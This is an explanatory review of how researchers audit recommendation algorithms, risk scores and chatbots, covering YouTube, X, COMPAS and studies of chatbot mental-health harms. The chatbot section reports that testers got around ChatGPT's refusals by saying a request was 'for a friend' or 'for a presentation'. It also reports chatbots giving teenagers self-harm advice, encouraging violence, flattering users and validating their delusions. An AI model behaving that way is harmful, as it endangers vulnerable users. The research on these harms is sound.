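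*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines how much these collections leave out by comparing them with what two test accounts were shown. One account recorded TikTok's For You feed for seven weeks before the German election of February 2025. The other recorded Instagram's Explore feed for 16 weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers then searched the TikTok Research API and the Meta Content Library for the more than 4,000 posts the accounts had collected.

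They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, TikTok's API provided 17% of the metadata fields that the website sends to a user's browser, and Meta's provided 42%. The missing Instagram fields include labels that seem to record moderation decisions, sharing limits and detected AI-generated content. Without them, a researcher cannot tell whether the platform had already restricted a harmful post.

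The loss of half the Instagram posts corresponds to an old rule that gave full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024, which would exclude 11.45% of posts in the same feed, and to 100 a year later, which would exclude 2.47%. The total loss today is probably larger than 2.47% because other content is still excluded, such as Stories, which disappear before the API can include them.

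Many of the TikTok videos in the quarter that the API searches missed may already have been unavailable on the platform. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the collected videos were no longer available there, and the researchers ran their API searches between March and June. Bekavac and Mayer count these videos as lost data, which is reasonable because users had already seen them. But a researcher who searched the API soon after the videos appeared might have found more of them.

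The widely quoted 83% loss of metadata comes from a different team's comparison in July 2023, which found 32 fields in TikTok's API and 186 in the data sent by its website. That figure also gives every field equal weight, whether it is a moderation label or a technical setting irrelevant to research on harm.

Because the study used one account per platform, it can show that large gaps exist but not how large they are for a typical user. Both accounts were set up as adult men in Switzerland and liked political posts during an election. An account that watched small creators would have lost more posts under Meta's follower rule, and one that watched celebrities would have lost fewer. The comparison between TikTok and Instagram also mixes the platform's effect with those of the country's politics, the dates and the account's behaviour.

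Bekavac and Mayer reply that the accounts only needed to collect posts, not to behave like real people. This is a good reply for checking whether a particular post is in the API, but the percentage of posts missing from the API still depends on which posts the accounts received.

The missing posts may not be a random selection. In the last check on TikTok, 54% of political videos were still online, compared with 79% of other videos. If harmful videos disappear faster, an estimate of harm based on the remaining videos would be too low. But only about a tenth of the feed was political, and the labelling instructions focused on support for one party, the far-right AfD, so this gap may not apply to political videos in general.

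Usage limits also restrict what researchers can do. Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 comment records a week. The ten most-commented posts in the two feeds each had at least 240,000 comments, so collecting the comments on any three of them would exceed the weekly limit.

### Public records of moderation

The EU requires platforms to send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Users don't have to volunteer their data, so the records don't have the selection bias of data donation. But the records contain only metadata, such as the type of violation and the date, so a researcher cannot check whether a removed post was harmful.

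The database also omits everything the platform failed to act on. Apart from mistaken removals, the number of actions depends on two unknown quantities:

actions = harmful posts × share the platform acts on

If removals of self-harm videos double, users may be posting twice as many, or the platform may be catching twice the share. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X. The database does not show whether TikTok has more harmful content, stricter rules or more thorough reporting.

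The same problem affects studies of change over time. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion actions reported in the eight months around the 2024 European elections. They found no meaningful change in enforcement around the vote, although several platforms had described special measures for it. As Tessa and colleagues acknowledge, either those measures had little effect or the database's categories were too broad to show it.

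Some records are plainly wrong. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn had reported acting on some posts before users published them. Researchers also need a platform's number of users to calculate rates, and that number can be unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues point out that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. The database is therefore better evidence of poor reporting than of how much harm users encounter.

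### Risk scores and new arrests

When software scores people and someone later records what happened to them, researchers can check whether the software's mistakes fall more heavily on one group. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, used public records requests to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched the scores to later criminal charges. The table shows the results, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

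| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new charge within two years | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those with a new charge | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Received a new charge, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica used the first two rows to argue that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the third row was the right test, because a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

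Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why they conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders rated lower risk. Then the false positive rate, FPR, which is the first row of the table, must be

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

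In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rate, p, was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a new program had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. Its false positive rate would still be about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. No program can make all three measures equal across the two groups unless they reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of error matters most, since more data would not settle the question.

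These records count new charges rather than all new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, p is too high for Black defendants, and some higher-risk ratings appear correct because of policing. Defendants in jail also have less opportunity to reoffend, so the decision made after the score can change the outcome used to judge the score.

The dispute led to a large body of research on which measures of fairness are compatible, and it made the Broward County file a standard test for new auditing methods. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found an error in the file. Among people followed for less than two years, ProPublica had dropped those without new charges but kept those with them. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

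### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used more complete records to study software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, and included the software's risk scores and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs.

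The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal priority, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the software was built to predict future medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

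A paired test would have missed the problem too. The software did not use race as an input, so an auditor who changed only the race on a patient's file would have got the same score both times. The harm became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health.

Diagnoses, like costs, can understate how sick people are if they rarely see a doctor. The researchers therefore also compared test results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

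Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the software's manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked it to investigate.

### Separating the algorithm from the user's choices

The health study could attribute the disparity to the software because the researchers had the score recorded before a doctor or patient acted on it. Records of a personalised feed rarely allow this, because recommendations and viewing habits influence each other.

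NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that, in data from one research project, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, the project's co-director, asks how much of this difference comes from the algorithm and how much from what people want, which the viewing records alone cannot show.

Controlling for past viewing helps only if the data include everything the platform responds to. The Washington Post's comparison of the videos shown before and after a full viewing illustrates the problem. Someone having a bad evening might watch a video about depression to the end, search for another and read the comments on a third. The next 50 videos would then include more about depression, but a researcher with only the viewing history would attribute the whole increase to the first video. To estimate how much that video contributed, the researcher would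 need a record of everything else the user did, and otherwise similar occasions when the same user skipped the video.

Even a complete record would not fully separate the user's choices from the algorithm's influence, because recommendations can change what people want. A user who first saw mental-health videos by chance might later search for them. Attributing those searches and the resulting videos entirely to either the user or the algorithm would misstate the algorithm's influence.

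## Where the two kinds of study disagree, and designs that combine them

The best-known conflict between active and passive studies is about whether YouTube leads people to extremist videos. Test accounts that followed its recommendations got more videos from extremist and conspiracy channels as they went on. In records of real viewers, most views of extremist videos came from people who already subscribed to such channels. Researchers have since designed studies that combine the two methods, and have made similar comparisons on X.

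### What YouTube offered 100,000 test accounts

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated browsers, each assigned one of five political leanings from very left to very right. The browsers had no registered accounts, but YouTube could recognise them by their cookies. Each browser played 100 videos of its assigned leaning for 30 seconds each. It then loaded the YouTube homepage and, starting from one of the videos it had played, followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

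The researchers estimated a video's slant from the people who had tweeted about it. They counted how many prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

Scores range from −1 (furthest left) to +1 (furthest right). The first video on the homepage matched the account's leaning 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. About thirty accounts that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right video also got mostly right-leaning homepages.

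As very-right accounts followed recommendations, the share of very-right videos they were shown peaked at the first step, at 1.7 times its starting level. By the last step, it had fallen to 37% above the starting level. Very-left accounts had no lasting increase. The very-right videos hardly became more extreme, with their average slant moving from +0.77 to +0.79.

An earlier version of the paper, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, said that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version weakened this claim, saying that the researchers did not find "meaningful increases in ideological extremity".

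The published paper does report an increase on another measure, the share of recommendations that came from channels on existing lists of "problematic" channels. That share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one such channel. A low rate can produce a figure like that, since an independent 2% chance at each of 20 steps would expose 33% of accounts. The lists are also broad, including white-nationalist and QAnon channels but also categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative".

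### What real viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a commercial browsing panel of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube between 2016 and 2019. In a typical month, about 0.05% of them got their YouTube news mainly from far-right channels. That group shrank slightly, but the share of all viewing time spent on far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

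Far-right videos did not become more common towards the end of long sessions, although they should have if recommendations drew people in step by step. People in the far-right group were also about three times as likely as other YouTube users to visit far-right websites, which suggests that their interest was not confined to YouTube.

The panel recorded which page each person had visited just before a video. For far-right videos, 41% of views followed a visit to an outside website, 36% followed another YouTube video, and 8% followed a visit to the YouTube homepage. The paper counts the homepage as an alternative to recommendation, but YouTube personalises its homepage too. Recommendations could therefore have led to about 44% of views of far-right videos, compared with about 51% for left-wing channels, so far-right videos did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

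The panel could not show which recommendations people had ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) captured these with a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. The study followed 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Experts had classified some channels as "extremist", such as those run by white supremacists, and others as "alternative", a looser category in which Joe Rogan's channel was the most prominent.

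Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist views. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

Chen and colleagues also gave the "rabbit hole" a definition that they could count. They added four conditions one at a time.

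| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Whether the last row is small depends on what someone uses it for. One visit in 10,000 is a very small share, but 3% of American adults is more than seven million people.

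The true figure may be higher, and Chen and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds. The extension did not work on phones. Even after weighting, only 19% of the people who installed it had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33% of the full survey sample. Most of the channels in question were on the right, so the study probably missed some of their audience.

### Why both results can be right

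A person watches a recommended video only if YouTube offers it and the person then selects it:

chance of watching = chance of an offer × chance of accepting the offer

The test accounts always accepted recommendations, which fixes the second term at 1. The browsing panel recorded only the combined result of both steps. Chen and colleagues' extension recorded the steps separately, and its data on offers largely agree with the test accounts' results. When people watched a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside it were for other alternative videos. Such recommendations were very rare when people watched mainstream news or anything else.

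*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small simulation to show how a system could push users who blindly follow its recommendations towards extreme videos without doing the same to users who choose what to watch. The simulation has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each user has a fixed preference for each topic, and only a few users like the far-left and far-right videos much.

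The simulated recommender looks for users with similar viewing histories. To score video j for user i, it takes the ten users k most similar to i and calculates what share of them watched j, giving more weight to closer matches:

score(i, j) = Σ cos(i, k) × s(k, j) / Σ cos(i, k)

Here cos(i, k) measures the similarity of two histories, and s(k, j) is 1 if user k watched the video and 0 if not. At each step the user gets 20 recommendations and picks one.

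In the first simulation, users picked videos at random, much as an audit script does. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. The starting share was close to neutral, since far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalogue.

In the second, users were more likely to pick what they liked. Those who started in the centre rarely got far-right recommendations, because their choices kept their histories similar to those of other moderates. No group watched more extreme content than it would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

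Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an existence proof. The model shows that the two sets of findings are compatible, but not that YouTube works this way. They tried only one set of parameters, and they assumed that users' tastes never change. Because nobody in the model can acquire a taste for far-right videos, it cannot show whether recommendations radicalise people.

### Bots that begin as copies of real users

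In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined real viewing histories with test accounts in a five-step method.

1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched.
2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60, so that YouTube has the same information about each.
3. Let one bot, the control, continue with the person's next 60 videos.
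4. Let the other three follow recommendations for 60 videos. One always takes the top video in the sidebar ("up next"), one picks at random from the sidebar and one picks at random from the homepage.
5. Score the partisanship of every video by its channel, and subtract each rule-following bot's average from the control's.

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Few of these people watched much far-right video, so the researchers oversampled those who did. They selected 125 "focal users", 32 with centrist histories and 93 with far-right ones. They repeated the experiment two or three times for each user, which produced 1,304 bot trajectories.

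A positive gap means the person's own path was more right-wing than the path of recommendations. The gap was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. These gaps are between a fifth and three-fifths of the standard deviation of partisan scores across all videos, which was 0.08. They come from a regression that also accounts for what the person watched in the first 60 videos. For "up next", each far-right video among those 60 widened the gap by 0.003, so ten of them would roughly double it.

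Following recommendations led heavy viewers of far-right content to more moderate videos than their own choices did, but made little difference for centrists. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, and another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

A second experiment tested what happens when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage changed more slowly when the bots had first watched 120 videos from a far-right history instead of 30.

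These results seem to contradict those from the 100,000 test accounts because the two studies use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared recommendations with a politically neutral feed and found that they leaned the same way as the account's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with what the user actually watched and found that they leaned less far. A feed can lean toward a user's politics and still be more moderate than the user's own viewing, as Haroon and colleagues' data show. Their very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos in training, yet about a third of the top homepage recommendations were not very-right.

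The bot design also does not show what users would have watched without recommendations, a record the paper says earlier studies lacked. The control bot repeats the path of a real person who had recommendations available and may have followed many of them. The design therefore compares following only recommendations with using an ordinary mixture of recommendations, searches, links and subscriptions. If YouTube's recommendations had given that person a taste for far-right videos two years earlier, the method would count the taste as the person's own preference.

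Several practical compromises make the results less certain. The panel covered only desktop computers. The bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had, compressing months of viewing into two or three days. Every video from a channel got the same score, and the main analysis dropped the 20% of videos that had no score.

### How current the YouTube evidence is

YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it calls borderline content. The panel study ends that year, Chen and colleagues' data come from 2020, and the counterfactual bots ran in early 2023. None of the three can show how YouTube behaves at the end of 2026, and the later two cannot show whether it radicalised people before the change.

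A recently published audit can rely on old data. *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, published in November 2026, covers YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its bots had no viewing history and followed autoplay for only four videos, so it is closer to the older audits than to the counterfactual design. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long.

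*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by using an imitation of YouTube built for the study. In four experiments with 8,883 people, the researchers controlled the recommendations and measured opinions afterwards. In the main design, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides.

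The slanted version changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their views about gun control or the minimum wage. This is good evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, since the slant was stronger than YouTube's own. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small vulnerable group.

The counterfactual method is harder to use on apps such as TikTok, where people mostly react to whatever video comes next instead of choosing from a list. After the bots diverge, the researcher needs a prediction of how the person would have reacted to videos they never saw. *PersonaAct* (2026) trains agents on demonstrations of real behaviour to make such predictions. For a video that the person watched for d seconds, an agent that predicts d̂ seconds earns this reward:

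reward = 1 − min(1, |d − d̂| / d)

The researchers then reverse the agent's preferences, so that it engages with what it used to skip, and measure how easily the feed changes. The result depends on how well the agent imitates the person. Replaying a recorded history avoids this uncertainty.

### X's feed seen from three sides

The chronological feed on X, formerly Twitter, is an obvious baseline, and the company, outside teams working with volunteers, and auditors with test accounts have all used it.

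Twitter had the strongest design, because it could randomly keep some users on the chronological feed and compare them with everyone else. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* reports that Twitter researchers Huszár and colleagues found that ranking amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones. The result describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought it, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

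Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, adapted the company's measure for volunteers with a browser extension. For any group of accounts that a volunteer follows, they calculated

amplification = (share of the group's tweets shown / share of all followed accounts' tweets shown − 1) × 100%

If a volunteer saw 10% of all tweets from followed accounts but 15% of those from right-wing politicians, the politicians' amplification would be 50%. This measure is calculated from what a reader receives, whereas the company's version uses the number of users an author reaches.

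Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, asked users to rate tweets from both of their feeds. Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, at 0.75 standard deviations.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the person's values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts X promoted from those accounts tended not to, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats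 (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive, so the gap between the parties is a firmer result than the small mismatch for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they dislike and that X treats those replies as signs of interest. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. But the evidence on individual behaviour comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

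Test accounts have produced similar findings. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) ran accounts that imitated users from different political communities. The ranked feed showed them more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources popular with both sides.

| Study | Evidence | What ranking increased |
|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Company experiment | Reach of Republican politicians, relative to Democratic ones |
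| Milli and colleagues | Real users' feeds | Partisan, hostile and angry tweets |
| *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* | Real users' feeds | Reach of right-leaning accounts |
| Epstein and colleagues | Volunteers' feeds | Posts at odds with users' stated values, especially for Democrats |
| Bandy and Diakopoulos | Test accounts | Niche partisan accounts |
| Morosini and colleagues | Test accounts | Right-leaning and toxic posts |

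The three kinds of study agree that ranking changes the political mix, usually in favour of the right or of more partisan content. This agreement is more convincing than any single result because the methods have different weaknesses. Studies that use volunteers' real accounts may attract unusual people, while studies that use test accounts need no volunteers but rely on accounts that behave oddly.

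The studies agree much less about why right-leaning posts reach a larger audience. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* offers posting style as one possible explanation. Simply predicting likes, as in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, could also favour the right. The larger audience is therefore not evidence that anyone at the company intended it.

### Changing the feeds of real people

Comparing two feeds shows what people see, but not how it affects them. To find out, researchers have to change the feeds of people who consent and compare those people with others whose feeds stay the same.

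Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, without X's involvement. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested switching in both directions. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports 4,965 participants.

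People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not detectably change. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on views, according to Nature Asia.

One likely reason for the asymmetry is that people on the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. An earlier study conducted with Meta found almost no political effect from switching off its algorithm. Scimex points out that such studies could not show whether the algorithm had shaped people's views before the studies began.

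This finding also weakens the more reassuring interpretation of the YouTube evidence. Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign that someone already wanted a channel's videos. But X's algorithm influenced which accounts people chose to follow, and YouTube's recommendations could have influenced subscriptions in the same way. None of the YouTube studies tested this by randomly giving recommendations to people who had not had them before.

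Browser extensions allow finer changes than switching between a platform's own feeds. An extension can reorder or hide posts before the user sees them, with a different rule for each randomly assigned group. But it can usually rearrange only what the platform has already sent. In the 2022 version of their paper, Haroon and colleagues describe a related tool that plays extra videos in the background when someone is not using YouTube, to make later recommendations more balanced. Liu and colleagues cite a later experiment by Haroon's group with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges increased the amount of balanced news they watched but did not detectably change their attitudes.

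The social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed for other users, so researchers can write a feed's whole algorithm. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that recommends academic papers to people who choose to subscribe. The feed's builders can receive every public post and can randomly assign users to different algorithms. So far, they have reported observations of how people use the feed, but no results from a randomized trial.

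*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (September 2026) studies the people who run Bluesky feeds, using interviews with 24 feed creators and two developers and an analysis of every public custom feed. It is not an experiment. An experiment on Bluesky could show whether a feature, such as giving replies extra weight, exposes people to more hostility. It would not show what X or YouTube does, and people who seek out a custom feed may react differently from those who accept the default.

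The table roughly compares the designs. The last column shows whether a study can be done without the company's help, not whether the company's terms of use allow it.

| Design | Realism | Control | Cost | Company consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Low, because scripts make the choices | High | Moderate | Not needed |
| Browsing panel or volunteers' extensions | High, but mostly desktop use | None over the feed | High for a large sample | Not needed |
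| Counterfactual bots | Real histories, then scripted choices | High after the histories diverge | High, since it needs both a panel and bots | Not needed |
| Imitation platform | Real people, short artificial sessions | High | High with thousands of participants | Not needed |
| Switching users between feeds | High | Limited to the feeds on offer | High, with weeks of participation and surveys | Not needed if users can choose their feed |
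| Reranking by extension | High on desktop | Limited to posts the platform has sent | High, with software to maintain as well | Not needed |
| Custom feed on an open platform | Real but self-selected users | High over ranking | Moderate, plus the work of attracting users | Not needed on Bluesky |
| Company experiment | Highest | High | Low for the company | Needed |

Combining methods can require substantial resources even without paying participants. In the main counterfactual experiment, the bots spent an estimated 640,975 minutes, or about 445 days, viewing content for 125 viewing histories on one platform.

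## Testing chatbots against reading their conversation records

An auditor can test a chatbot with a single question, or send the same question hundreds of times through an API and read every answer. This takes much less work than training accounts on a video feed. But some of the most serious harms, such as delusions that a chatbot encourages, can develop over weeks of private conversation that usually only the user and the company can read.

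### Posing as vulnerable users

For *Fake friend*, a 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, whose themes were mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They recorded conversations of up to two hours, guided by a fixed list of prompts. When ChatGPT refused, they easily got around the refusal by saying that the request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". The group's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) says that one persona received advice on self-harm within two minutes. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans.

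The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT's API and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. Vilcarino (2025) says in Education Week that each persona had 20 set prompts, so the responses came from no more than 60 different prompts. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the 1,200 responses were independent, but about 13 points if each prompt nearly always gets the same kind of answer, because the test would then have only about 60 independent observations.

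Both margins apply to prompts like the ones on the list, and nobody knows how closely those prompts resemble what real 13-year-olds ask. Requests through the API, which is meant for software developers, may also bypass some of the app's protections. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT could give a teenager dangerous advice in August 2025, and that getting it took little effort.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used one language model to play the user in conversations of many turns with nine chatbots, because a fixed list of prompts is poorly suited to studying how a conversation develops. Each of the 30 simulated users combined one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six intentions, such as seeking approval for a risky decision. The researchers told the simulating model not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or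 crime. Automated judges then scored each turn and each conversation as a whole.

This design can show at what point a conversation becomes dangerous, and it tests every chatbot with the same simulated users. But the paper describes these users as approximations of clinical presentations, not calibrated copies of real patients. Users who gave up sooner or became more insistent could produce a different failure rate.

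### Conversations from people who report harm

Some users have given researchers their conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of these cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage in the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%, but this is probably the discouragement figure used by mistake.

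These replies went to real people in crisis, and a persona test cannot reproduce that. But many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the percentages cannot be applied to other users.

The study also lacks a comparison group, which makes causes hard to identify. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to exchange them. Comparing these logs with those of heavy users who came to no harm would help show whether the chatbot behaved differently in the harmful cases.

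A language model did most of the labelling. Two researchers then read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They could not read all the unflagged messages, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

Questionnaires reach more people but provide less detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied some of the chat logs. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners or others wrote 90. Clinicians found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

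The answers depended partly on who was reporting. Loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in reports by other people than in self-reports. Someone who has lost insight may not realise it, and relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases.

In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, so the update may have contributed. But the group began collecting reports in August 2025, which would also favour recent cases. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as an early warning signal, not evidence of prevalence or cause.

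### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can also use donated logs in an active test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. For each user message, a model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which another model scored. The researchers then returned to the original conversation for the next message.

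This method tests a reply in a realistic setting, but only one reply at a time. A person who had received a better answer earlier might have written something different next, just as a YouTube viewer offered different videos might have chosen differently.

The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of the scored replies. The rate was 15.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but its rate was only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again.

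The rate fell because the researchers had selected conversations in which the original chatbot behaved badly. A chatbot's replies vary, so a second attempt at its worst conversations will usually look better even if the model hasn't changed. A company that compared GPT-5.4 with the original replies would therefore overstate its progress, and the rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline.

Conversation length also mattered. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Tests that use only short conversations may therefore miss much of the risk to people who talk to a chatbot for weeks.

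### What a company can count

A company can search far more of its users' conversations than any outsider. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
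| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts 0.07% of them at 560,000 people and 0.15% at 1.2 million.

As with other rare harms, small errors in detection can change these figures a lot. If p is the true share of users with a sign, the share that the software flags is

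flagged share = p × share of real cases caught + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose the software catches 80% of real cases and flags 0.15% of users. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share is about 0.19%, or 1.5 million people. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. OpenAI discusses this problem in its post but gives neither error rate, and warns that the estimates may change materially.

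A weekly figure also cannot show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

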